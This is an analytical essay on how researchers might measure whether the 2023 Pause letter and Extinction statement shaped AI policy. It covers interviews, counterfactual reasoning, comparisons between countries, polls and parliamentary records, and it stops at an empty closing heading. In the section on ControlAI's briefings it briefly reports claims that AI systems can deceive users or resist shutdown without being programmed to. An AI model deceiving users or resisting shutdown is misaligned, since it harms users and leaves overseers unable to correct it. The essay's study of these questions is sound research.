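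Many professional evaluators do not take even these precautions. *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025) reviewed 36 evaluations of lobbying and advocacy programmes that the Dutch government had funded in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Interviewers often began with questions about the programme and only then asked what had been achieved and why. The evaluations earned on average no more than 17% of the available marks for their handling of bias. Few tried to avoid leading people towards an answer. In one that did, neither the researchers nor the interviewees knew who had commissioned the work.

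### What officials do with expert opinion

If an official says, unprompted, that the Extinction statement mattered, the next question is how it mattered. The American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several ways governments use research, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises them. In instrumental use, officials apply research directly to a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how they understand a problem. In tactical use, it helps them argue for or against a particular proposal. Other scholars add symbolic use, such as the US government's distribution of Einstein's letter after the bomb had been built.

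Weiss thought that research rarely influenced decisions directly, and that this required "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". In her view, as quoted by Carrie Conaway, officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". It would have been especially difficult to base a decision directly on the Extinction statement because it proposed no policy. If it influenced governments, it probably did so by making officials think of AI as a possible catastrophe, comparable to a pandemic. The Pause letter listed regulatory measures, so it gave officials more to apply directly.

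Conceptual influence is hard to detect in an interview. Weiss described ideas filtering into officials' thinking over time, often from many studies at once. An official who absorbed an idea this way may sincerely deny that it came from any particular text. Weiss called this process "enlightenment," but she warned that many ideas that spread this way are oversimplified or wrong, and that the result may equally resemble "endarkenment."

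Tactical use of research may still influence policy. Weiss observed that agencies sometimes use research to deflect criticism, or associate with well-known researchers for prestige. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* reports that she also thought research was more likely to make a difference if partisans were ready to fight for it.

A policymaker can truthfully say in an interview that she "used" a statement whether or not it affected a decision. Suppose an adviser has wanted an AI summit since January. In June she shows the Extinction statement to a sceptical finance official, who drops his objections. The statement has not changed her mind, but it has influenced the decision if he would otherwise have blocked the summit. If he had already agreed in May and she only quoted the statement in the press release, it would have made no difference to the decision to hold the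 summit.

Christensen (2022), in *Studying expert influence*, criticises Weiss's categories because they describe what officials do with expertise but do not show how much influence the experts had. A government might appoint an expert commission purely for show, and the commission might still change the policy. The National Research Council adds that officials probably can't draw sharp distinctions between the categories. An interviewer will therefore learn more by asking to whom an adviser showed the statement, and what happened next, than by asking whether it persuaded her or gave her political cover.

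### Where the answers go wrong

Policymakers' memories can be unreliable. Dür notes that people reinterpret the past in light of what they know now and connect unrelated events into a story. GPT-4 and the two statements all appeared within three months, and an official interviewed several years later could easily put them in the wrong order. Dated documents can correct such errors. An interviewer can also bring a timeline, but should not show it until the open questions are finished.

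People also overestimate the importance of individuals and organisations, including their own, compared with broader social forces. Sharma Waddington and colleagues found that very few evaluations examined other explanations for a success. One that did, on energy and the environment, credited the campaigners' strategies but pointed to the decentralisation of the energy sector and growing public concern about climate change as well. In the case of the 2023 statements, organisers, officials and politicians might each overstate their own part while describing real events.

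Interviewees may also exaggerate out of politeness. They sometimes say what they think the interviewer hopes to hear, so an official who knows that a researcher worries about AI may give the warnings too much credit. Even when officials don't know the researcher's views, Christensen expects them to over-report experts' influence somewhat, because they like to present policy as based on knowledge. Their wish to appear independent has the opposite effect, so adjusting every answer in the same direction can't correct for both biases.

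The value of interviews depends as much on whom researchers can reach as on what those people say. In *Interviewing policymaker elites*, Cairney, Williams and Head (2026) argue that email and video calls have made interviews with policymakers easier to arrange, but that officials have become more reluctant to speak frankly. Access often depends on personal connections, and researchers can end up interviewing whoever is easiest to find or feels least at risk. For AI policy, this could favour former advisers who still attend AI conferences over civil servants who now work on pensions or transport. Mapping everyone with a stake in the outcome would show whose views are missing, but only three of the evaluations in the Dutch review did this.

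Officials who agree to talk may give only the official line. Cairney and colleagues describe several ways around this, each with a drawback. Switching off the recorder may encourage candour, but then nobody else can check what was said. Deferring to officials may make them more forthcoming, but a deferential interviewer is less likely to challenge them. The most revealing interviews may therefore be the ones that other researchers can't verify, and published quotations may be blander than the rest of what officials said.

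Even if researchers could interview everyone involved in a decision, the sample would be small. Christensen notes that usually only a few people know first-hand who influenced a particular decision. Interviewing a hundred civil servants about the Bletchley summit would not help much if only five people took part in the discussions that led to it.

### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, is among the most important of these witnesses. In September 2025, the committee that advised former British ministers on new jobs (ACOBA) considered his application to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". The committee was checking for conflicts of interest and did not investigate where the idea for the summit came from. But if the description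 is right, what persuaded Sunak matters more than what persuaded most other officials.

The committee found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic job. The Cabinet Office confirmed that he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had never met the company one-to-one. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee advised that the role should involve no lobbying of the British government, and Anthropic agreed to the conditions.

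Sunak's later testimony still needs checking, even if he is honest. He had agreed to advise Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Extinction statement. If Sunak now credited the statement with persuading him, he would be praising a warning that the company's head had backed. Long contact with people who worry about extreme risks could also change how he remembers his own concerns in 2023. Concern for his reputation could instead lead him to give the statement too little credit, since any former prime minister might prefer to say he recognised a danger before the experts pointed it out.

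The committee's letter also mentions a meeting that could help test Sunak's memory. On 24 May 2023, six days before the Extinction statement, he met Amodei and other leading figures in AI. If the meeting notes show that the executives warned him about extreme risks, he may have learned little from the public statement. If the subject barely came up, and his own notes or instructions changed in June, the statement becomes a more plausible influence. A researcher would want those notes, his remarks from the time and the recollections of attendees with no connection to Anthropic.

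### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

Few first-hand accounts of the 2023 statements come from interviews designed to measure influence. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories of the Pause letter, who could explain why they signed but not how ministers reacted.

In September 2024 ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities), began briefing members of the British Parliament and asking them to support a campaign statement. The statement's opening sentence repeats the Extinction statement's main claim and attributes it to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading companies. By early 2026 the staff member who leads this work had given more than 140 briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the campaign.

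According to ControlAI, many parliamentarians knew little about the subject when the briefings began, and were very surprised to learn that no engineer deliberately programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. This is some evidence against the claim that the Extinction statement had a strong influence. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of experts' concerns, but well over a year later many members of one of the parliaments most involved in AI policy still seemed unfamiliar with the problem. The evidence is weaker for ministers and their advisers, who could have followed the debate closely while most backbenchers ignored it.

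The campaign also shows how a statement can be useful long after publication. Before the campaign, some MPs and parliamentary staff told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to a text containing the word "extinction", but some of their colleagues later did. The Extinction statement may have helped by letting politicians cite eminent scientists instead of making an alarming claim on their own authority. But the briefings, newer AI models and the example of colleagues who had already signed could also explain the support, and ControlAI acknowledges that outside factors contributed.

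The figures can't show how persuasive the briefings were. Dividing the 100 supporters by the 140 meetings would not give a success rate, because one figure counts people and the other counts meetings. We would also need to know how many parliamentarians declined a meeting or refused to sign afterwards. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually willing to sign campaign statements. ControlAI also has an interest in showing that briefings work, since it argues that advocacy deserves more resources.

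A better test would be to survey parliamentarians about several technologies before any briefing, offer briefings to a randomly chosen half, and survey everyone again later. But this would only measure the effect of ControlAI's meetings in 2024 and afterwards, and could not show what the same people thought in May 2023, before they heard of the Extinction statement.

### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

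Sharma Waddington and colleagues borrow a comparison from Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), who likened advocacy to venture capital, in which most investments fail but a few return enough to justify the rest. A failed campaign may therefore have been a reasonable bet. It may even have been well run, because an economic shock or a change of government can defeat good work. Likewise, a campaign followed by a new law may have been lucky in its timing.

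Campaigns can also undermine each other. Private advocacy depends on trust between campaigners and officials, which public pressure can damage. But campaigners who seem too close to a government or company may lose credibility with the public. An open letter that gets an issue onto front pages could therefore make officials less willing to meet its organisers, or make a more moderate group seem like a reasonable alternative. An evaluation of the letter alone would miss both effects.

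One response is to assess many groups together over several years. A comment in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes seven reports that did this for advocacy and community organising in 13 US states. Each report followed a set of organisations over five years. A comparable study of warnings about AI would have to list the open letters and campaigns of the period, including those that officials ignored. Starting with two famous statements that came just before a burst of policymaking would make such warnings look more effective than they usually are.

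## What can comparison with other countries and earlier plans show?

Archives and interviews can show how officials reached a decision. Researchers can also compare that decision with a different one made in another country, with a plan that officials wrote before the statements appeared, or with an imagined 2023 in which nobody published the statements.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments, researchers can test whether a cause mattered in only two ways. They can imagine the same case without the cause, or they can look for similar real cases where the cause was absent. A single case isn't enough because it leaves too few "degrees of freedom", which are the number of cases minus the number of explanations minus one. Anyone who explains the Bletchley summit by the Pause letter has one case and one explanation, which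 gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding ChatGPT and GPT-4 as rival explanations makes it −3. When the number is negative, the facts fit too many explanations to favour any of them, so the researcher has to add cases, real or imagined.

### Imagining 2023 without the statements

Many historians distrust imagined alternatives to what happened. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Levy (2015) warns in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people invent to support what they already believe. Campaigners can imagine that ministers would have ignored AI all year without the letter, and sceptics that civil servants had already planned everything.

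In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. The researcher should state exactly what changes and what would follow, keep the assumptions consistent with each other, and alter as little of history as possible. The rule connecting the change to its result should agree with established theory and with established statistics, and it should make predictions checkable in other cases.

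A counterfactual can most easily keep its changes to history small when events nearly went the other way. Levy's examples include the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which could easily have failed, and the US election of 2000, which a few ballots in Florida could have reversed. But a small change may not alter the outcome being studied. Levy cites a study by Frank Harvey which concluded that Al Gore, as president, would probably have invaded Iraq too.

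The Pause letter also had a near miss. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), someone shared it on social media while it was still under embargo, and people maliciously added false names before the organisers were ready to publish. If the organisers had been embarrassed enough to cancel it, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the companies and the governments of the day would all have been the same. A world in which no prominent researcher worried about extreme risks would require a much larger change, because some researchers with such worries were already advising governments or running AI labs.

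How the cause disappears also matters. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have had bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if he had skipped the shopping. He recommends removing only the oatmeal. Similarly, a Pause letter cancelled over false signatures is different from one that nobody wanted to sign.

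Fearon puts most weight on cotenability, the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with everything else the researcher holds fixed. This requirement makes ChatGPT and GPT-4 awkward confounders. We can imagine GPT-4 without the Pause letter, but not the reverse, because the letter asked for a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4. It is therefore better to ask what governments would have done without the letter than what effect the letter would have had without GPT-4. Fearon expects specific decisions to meet the requirement more easily than large forces such as nationalism, and publishing the letter was a specific decision.

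Levy adds that events can return to their original course after a change. If the letter had never appeared, the Center for AI Safety might still have published its statement in May, or officials might have heard the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton. The letter could then have had an effect in April that made no difference by November. A scenario without either statement involves a larger change, and its consequences are harder to predict.

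People who say that the letter produced the summit are usually vaguest about the causal rule behind their claim. They probably assume something like "governments act on a technology when eminent scientists warn that it is dangerous". Stating the rule lets us test it against earlier cases. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, which many leading researchers supported. The principles said that people should plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to its importance. No government founded an AI safety institute in the next six years.

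So the rule is too simple. A more plausible version is that such warnings work once politicians and voters can see for themselves what the technology does. If so, ChatGPT and the statements may have changed policy only in combination, and asking which of them caused the change has no good answer. But this version was fitted to two cases after the event. Virmajoki also points out that when a prediction fails, a background assumption may be wrong rather than the rule. The Asilomar principles were more a list of aspirations than a warning, so their failure to produce an institute may be weak evidence about whether warnings work.

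### Why the usual statistics don't work

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy with a synthetic control. For example, to study a Californian anti-smoking programme that began in 1988, they combined data from other American states into an artificial California whose smoking rates had followed the same path as the real state's until the programme started. They estimated the programme's effect from the later gap between the two. The method needs places that the programme did not reach.

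Each of the 2023 statements reached every country with an internet connection on the same day, so there are no unexposed countries to combine into a "synthetic Britain", an estimate of what Britain would have done without the statements. Governments also watched each other, so even one that had missed both statements would have heard about the British summit.

A before-and-after comparison within one country cannot isolate the effect of the Pause letter, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter and about two weeks before the letter became widely known. Suppose a parliament discussed AI twice a week before the middle of March and ten times a week in April. The eight extra weekly discussions combine the effects of GPT-4 and the letter with whatever was still building up from ChatGPT. Only the two weeks between GPT-4's release and the letter becoming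 widely known show the effect of GPT-4 without the letter, and parliaments rarely respond to anything that quickly.

A before-and-after test would also pick up decisions unrelated to either statement. The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the same day newspapers were reporting the letter. Governments take months to write such papers, so the letter can't have produced it, but on a graph of policy announcements it would look like an effect of the letter.

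The effect of the Extinction statement is slightly easier to isolate, because no model release as prominent as GPT-4 came just before it. But the White House had met the heads of the leading AI companies in early May, Sam Altman had testified to the US Senate in mid-May, and Rishi Sunak had met three of the executives six days before the statement.

Researchers could instead compare countries by their exposure to the statements, asking whether governments did more where the press covered them heavily or where many signatories lived. But Fearon shows that such a statistical comparison also relies on a counterfactual. It assumes that if a country's exposure had been different, the other causes of its policy would have been much the same. That is hard to believe here, because the countries with the most signatories, such as the United States, Britain and Canada, also have the most AI researchers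 and some of the largest AI companies. Their governments had more reasons to act on AI, with or without an open letter.

### Who created an institute, and who did not

Comparing countries still helps rule out explanations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes seven jurisdictions that had an AI safety institute or something similar by October 2024.

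| Jurisdiction | Body | Funding | Role and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2023 | £100 million until 2030 | Tests models and does research, but cannot regulate |
| US | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 | Tests models and develops standards, but cannot regulate |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Unclear | Tests models and develops standards, but cannot regulate |
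| EU | AI Office, early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Regulates AI across the EU and also tests models |
| Canada | AI safety institute, funding announced April 2024 | C$50 million | Expected to test models |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, funded in 2022 and designated as the country's institute in May 2024 | $37 million to set up | Research |
| France | AI Evaluation Center, by October 2024 | Unclear | Tests models, with more emphasis on innovation |

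By 2026 the international network of these bodies had grown to ten members with the addition of Australia, Kenya and South Korea, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). Most of the world's governments could therefore have read the same two statements but created nothing comparable, so the statements were not enough on their own. They also didn't determine the form of the response, since the EU created a regulator while Britain, the United States and Japan created testing bodies without regulatory powers.

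Governments responded differently partly because they already had different work under way. The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, so when the statements appeared, it already had a law in progress and somewhere to put new staff. Singapore gave an existing research centre a new title. Araujo and colleagues found that France gave more weight to innovation, and that people in India who discussed the idea were mainly interested in health, education and agriculture.

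Another possible explanation is that governments acted where the leading companies were. This fits the United States and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It doesn't fit Japan, which had no company at the frontier but had led the G7's work on AI in 2023. Japan may have acted for diplomatic reasons or imitated other countries. There are again too few cases to test the explanations statistically. By Fearon's arithmetic, three early institutes and two explanations leave 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom.

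The three early institutes count as fewer than three independent cases, because countries imitated one another. Araujo and colleagues do not try to explain why the institutes emerged, but they judge that the British process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who objected that societies with the same custom may have borrowed it from one another and so don't count as separate evidence. If Japan copied Britain, the Japanese institute isn't independent evidence that the statements worked. Imitation also makes the British case more important, because anything that decided it would have had effects well beyond Britain.

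Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* notes. Late that year the international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became, in a UK government announcement, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its AI consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported. The text of the Extinction statement stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why governments used the language of safety in 2023 and avoided it in 2025. The most likely reason is that both countries had new governments by then,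 with different priorities. This makes it probable that the previous governments' priorities had much to do with the original choice of "safety" in the names.

### Comparing a policy with its own earlier drafts

A country's earlier plans are often a better comparison than another country, because the political system, the officials and the companies are mostly the same. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes this comparison for the EU's AI Act. In the first draft, from April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, and appeared next to health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe". Deepak P. concludes that the new enthusiasm for AI safety had already influenced the law and drawn attention away from less visible harms, such as discrimination.

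He may be right about the trend, but the comparison is weak because the first text is a legal draft and the second is a press release, and press officers write differently from lawyers. A fair test would compare the draft articles with the final ones. Even then, a change of emphasis might not be due to the open letters, because ChatGPT was released between the two versions and could explain the change by itself.

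Political scientists have a more systematic method, called preference attainment. Dür explains that it compares what an actor wanted with what the government finally did. One version, which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied to 15 European legislative proposals, also takes account of where the government started:

**attainment = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|**

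Suppose a government moves from 2 to 4 on a scale where 0 is no regulation of AI and 10 is a moratorium. An open letter that called for 10 scores |10 − 2| − |10 − 4| = 8 − 6 = 2. An industry association that wanted 5 scores |5 − 2| − |5 − 4| = 3 − 1 = 2. A charity that wanted 7 but never spoke to anybody about it also scores |7 − 2| − |7 − 4| = 5 − 3 = 2.

The method gives credit too generously, because *attainment* means getting what you want, which can happen without any effort. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) analyses a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little. Governments tend to look after some economically important interests without being asked. If a large industry wanted the same rule as the Pause letter and got it, the letter's score would rise along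 with the industry's.

Measuring influence requires comparing the government's final position with the counterfactual, the position it would have taken without the letter, rather than with its starting position. If the government would have reached 4 anyway, the letter's influence is zero. If it would otherwise have retreated to 1, the letter's influence is three, which is more than the simple score suggests. Even the simpler choice of a baseline affects results. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success in the EU differ according to whether they include a reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new one were agreed.

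Scoring only by closeness to the final outcome can also understate the influence of a letter that asked for a moratorium. In the example, the association ends up 1 away from its ideal and the letter 6 away, so the association looks far more influential although both scores moved by the same amount. Dür suspects that one such study gave the United States less influence than the EU or Japan over the 1992 climate convention because American preferences were more extreme.

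### The Pause letter's requests, one by one

Official proposals from before 22 March 2023 show what governments were considering before they could have read the letter, so they give a rough idea of what governments would have done without it. The table below counts a request as adopted if at least one major jurisdiction had formally adopted it by December 2026, even if the rules did not yet apply. It then excludes anything that was already in one of those earlier proposals.

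| Request | Adopted by December 2026? | Official proposal before 22 March 2023? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs pause for six months | No | – | Nothing |
| Governments impose a moratorium | No | – | Nothing |
| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | In part. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | In part. NIST published a voluntary framework for AI risks in January 2023 | Protocols specific to the most capable models |
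| Research refocused on making existing systems safer | Not a government decision | – | Cannot be scored |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in the EU's draft of April 2021 | Nothing |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and computing power | In part. Developers must notify the EU of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Not in the 2021 draft | Most of what was adopted |
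| Provenance and watermarking | Mostly, in the EU and China, but not to trace leaked models | Yes. Chinese labelling rules took effect in January 2023, and the EU's 2021 draft required disclosure of deepfakes | Little |
| Auditing and certification | In part, for high-risk uses in the EU | Yes, in the 2021 draft | Little |
| Liability for harm | In part. The EU extended product liability to software in 2024 | Yes, the European Commission proposed this in September 2022 | Nothing |
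| Public funding for safety research | Yes, including in the UK and Canada | In part. Singapore funded its centre in 2022, and the UK promised an AI taskforce on 13 March 2023 | The amount, and the focus on advanced models |
| Institutions for economic and political disruption | Not on the scale the letter described | – | Nothing |

Governments at least partly adopted seven of the ten requests, leaving out the one to researchers. Only three of those seven had not been proposed earlier, and all three were adopted only partly. These three focus on frontier AI: safety protocols for the most capable models, tracking by computing power, and money to study advanced systems. Most earlier proposals instead regulated AI according to its use, in hiring or policing for example. If the letter influenced the content of policy, it most likely did so through these three requests.

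But OpenAI had raised that idea before the letter did, and GPT-4 itself made general-purpose models an obvious subject for legislation. The remaining decisions therefore deserve process tracing, but this comparison alone can't attribute them to anyone. More searching could only reduce their number, since finding an earlier proposal would remove another row.

Removing a row doesn't prove that the letter had no influence on that policy either, because proposals often fail. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws on liability. One became the product liability law in the table, but the Commission withdrew the other, which dealt specifically with AI, in 2025. If the letter saved a proposal that was at risk of failing, or persuaded legislators to strengthen it, removing the row would miss that effect.

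The table is also generous because it counts a match from any government. With so many governments, almost any reasonable request will find a match somewhere, and a table limited to binding US federal law would have far fewer. The table also gives every request the same weight. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on only a fifth of its issues but deserves to be called influential because those include all the ones it cares about most. The Pause letter's organisers, by contrast, did not get the pause that the letter was named for.

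Scoring more laws would not solve these problems. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, that rates AI policies on how strongly they emphasise five priorities, including safety and national security. They caution that scores from commercial language models, which many policymakers now use to assess bills, vary with the prompt and the model. A tool like theirs could compare hundreds of laws with the letter's requests in an afternoon, but it is designed to measure how well they match, not to explain why they do.

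### Creating a policy or bringing it forward

Without the statements, a government might never have founded an AI safety institute, or it might have founded the same one the following summer. Both cases count as influence, but they are very different. In December 2023, the government would have had no institute in either case without the statements. By December 2024, it would have had one in the second case but not the first.

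Suppose the statements did affect the decision to create a British institute in November 2023. Without them, there was a 70% chance that the government would have created the same body nine months later, and a 30% chance that it would not have done so within five years. Over those five years, the expected difference is:

0.7 × 9 months + 0.3 × 60 months = 6.3 + 18 = 24.3 months of an institute's work

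The less likely possibility accounts for about three quarters of the 24.3 months. If the government would certainly have created the institute anyway, the difference falls to nine months. Both figures assume that the statements mattered. If the chance of that is only one in five, the 24.3 months falls to about five.

Opening an institute nine months earlier can still be useful because AI moves so fast. An institute that opens in November can test models that would otherwise have gone on sale before anyone in government had looked at them. If other countries were waiting to copy Britain, a later British institute would have delayed theirs too.

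Government records from early 2023 should differ between the two cases. A plan from that time for a testing body to open in 2024, with a budget line and a civil servant in charge, would suggest that the statements at most brought the institute's opening forward. A record of a minister rejecting the idea in the same months would make it more plausible that the statements helped create the institute.

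## Did the statements change what the public, the press and legislators attended to?

Policymakers must notice a warning before they can act on it, so attention is the first link between the 2023 statements and any policy. It is also the link with the most data, because newspapers, polls and parliamentary records are dated and mostly public. Most studies of the period compare either the time before and after ChatGPT's release or one whole year with another. Both methods put the two statements and GPT-4 in the same period, so these studies cannot separate the effects of the statements from those of GPT-4.

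Research on political attention often starts from a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who found that the press influences which issues people think about more than what they think of them, an effect called agenda-setting. Attention does not always pass from the press to the public and then to politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that US state legislators respond to public concern, whereas Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s followed the parties' views on computers and robots. Attention to an open letter might therefore spread from worried voters to politicians or in the other direction.

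### Newspapers

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers for articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these 74 up and judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential threat) or no risk.

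Of the 74 articles, 31 were classed as short-term, 11 as long-term and 32 as neither. Articles became much more frequent from January 2023, and the increase was largest for short-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and dominated the discussion of long-term risk, while no politician wrote about long-term risk. The numbers are small enough for one person to affect them, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

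We can attribute this change only to the period, not to either statement. One of the long-term articles, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared in *Göteborgs-Posten* on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the Pause letter. Six days later the same newspaper ran a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, co-wrote that piece, so a colleague coded it. Swedish readers had seen both the warning and the complaint that it was a distraction before either statement came out.

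Looking only at opinion pages also misses news reports, where a letter with famous signatories would probably get most of its coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) samples the media more broadly and sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe. After ChatGPT's launch, leaders and experts became more prominent, and more sentences reported somebody making a statement. That spring's open letters may have contributed to the increase, but the category covers almost anyone saying anything. The comparison also again measures change from ChatGPT's launch rather than from the letters.

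### Polls

The think tank Rethink Priorities polled Americans about both statements soon after they appeared. In April 2023, it surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed one. On 2 and 3 June, a few days after the Extinction statement, it showed the statement's text to 2,407 adults and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. These figures do not measure the statements' influence, because people can agree with a statement they had not seen before the poll.

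Both polls also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, which makes them the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the Extinction statement. Between April and June, the share who worried "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. The pollsters summarised the difference as the chance that a randomly chosen person in June was more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, counting ties as half:

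**P(June > April) + ½ × P(June = April) = 52%**

The pollsters could not rule out a result of 50%, which would mean that nothing had changed. Between the two polls, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Sam Altman had testified to the Senate and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement. Together, these events had at most a small effect on everyday worry. But some people may not have heard about the statement by 3 June, and people can think a problem is important without worrying about it every day.

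Neither poll can show the effect of the Pause letter, because both came after it. In January 2023, before the letter, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and got 70%. Differences in wording and in the available answers could easily account for the extra 15 points, without any effect from GPT-4 or the Pause letter. Between the same two polls, the share who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 9% to 48%, which a letter warning of catastrophe is unlikely to have caused. Rethink Priorities suspected that differences in the questions and answer options were partly responsible for that rise.

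AI Impacts, a research group that collected the year's polls on a pause, cautions that several of the organisations behind them, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas.

Search data show little sign of a lasting change in public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both statements and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

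### Local officials in the United States

The clearest change in officeholders' views appears in a repeated survey reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
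| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Asking the same questions twice avoids the problem with the Monmouth comparison, but it cannot separate the effects of events that happened in the same twelve months. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT, but say they cannot rule out other influences. The 18-point rise in support for regulation therefore cannot be attributed to any single event in that period.

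The dates of the second survey might allow a better test. The Extinction statement appeared on 30 May, so researchers could compare officials who answered shortly before it with those who answered shortly after. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference between them would be evidence of the statement's immediate effect.

Even that would reveal little about the people who planned the summit or the executive order. Of the local officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

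### Parliaments and Congress

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, part of its yearly AI Index, counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the world's legislative proceedings in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

These totals are less reliable than they look. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), published a year later, gives only 1,557 mentions for 2023. Comparing that number with the older figure for 2022 gives a rise of 25%. Interest was also growing long before the statements. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the 2019–2021 Congress mentioned AI more than three times as often as the previous one.

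So mentions of AI would probably have risen in 2023 even without any open letter. The counts also don't show whether legislators were discussing extinction or copyright. A monthly count of speeches that mention AI together with "extinction" or "existential risk" would be more useful, particularly if it covered the weeks just before and after each statement.

For now, individual exchanges provide better evidence. On 30 March 2023, a day after the Pause letter became widely known, a British MP asked the government to respond to it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the answer of 17 April, in which the minister Paul Scully noted that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine. We can safely attribute the MP's question to the letter because it mentions the letter by name. But it was a single question, and the false signatures had given the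 minister a reason to be wary.

In May a member of the House of Lords asked about Hinton's warnings, and the government, in a reply also on Parallel Parliament, pointed to its March white paper. On 24 July the Lords debated advanced AI. In Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), one peer listed the concentration of power, mass surveillance, disinformation and job losses, but chose to spend a five-minute speech on existential risk. The peer thanked a young researcher in Cambridge who studied AI risk, so personal contact may have mattered more than either statement.

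The statements seem to have had a limited effect, if any, on Congress. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used AI models to search for every member's public remarks on AI. It found that few members took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The models found no substantial remarks about AI from 151 members, according to the narrated version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The author admits that the method is subjective and noisy, but a large and lasting effect should have been more visible in members' remarks by January 2026.

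Hearing from a witness in person may affect legislators more than reading headlines does. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson, who agreed with a witness at a later hearing that people might have "become numb to the headlines" about AI's dangers. Johnson suspected that the testimony had still scared many of the committee's members.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

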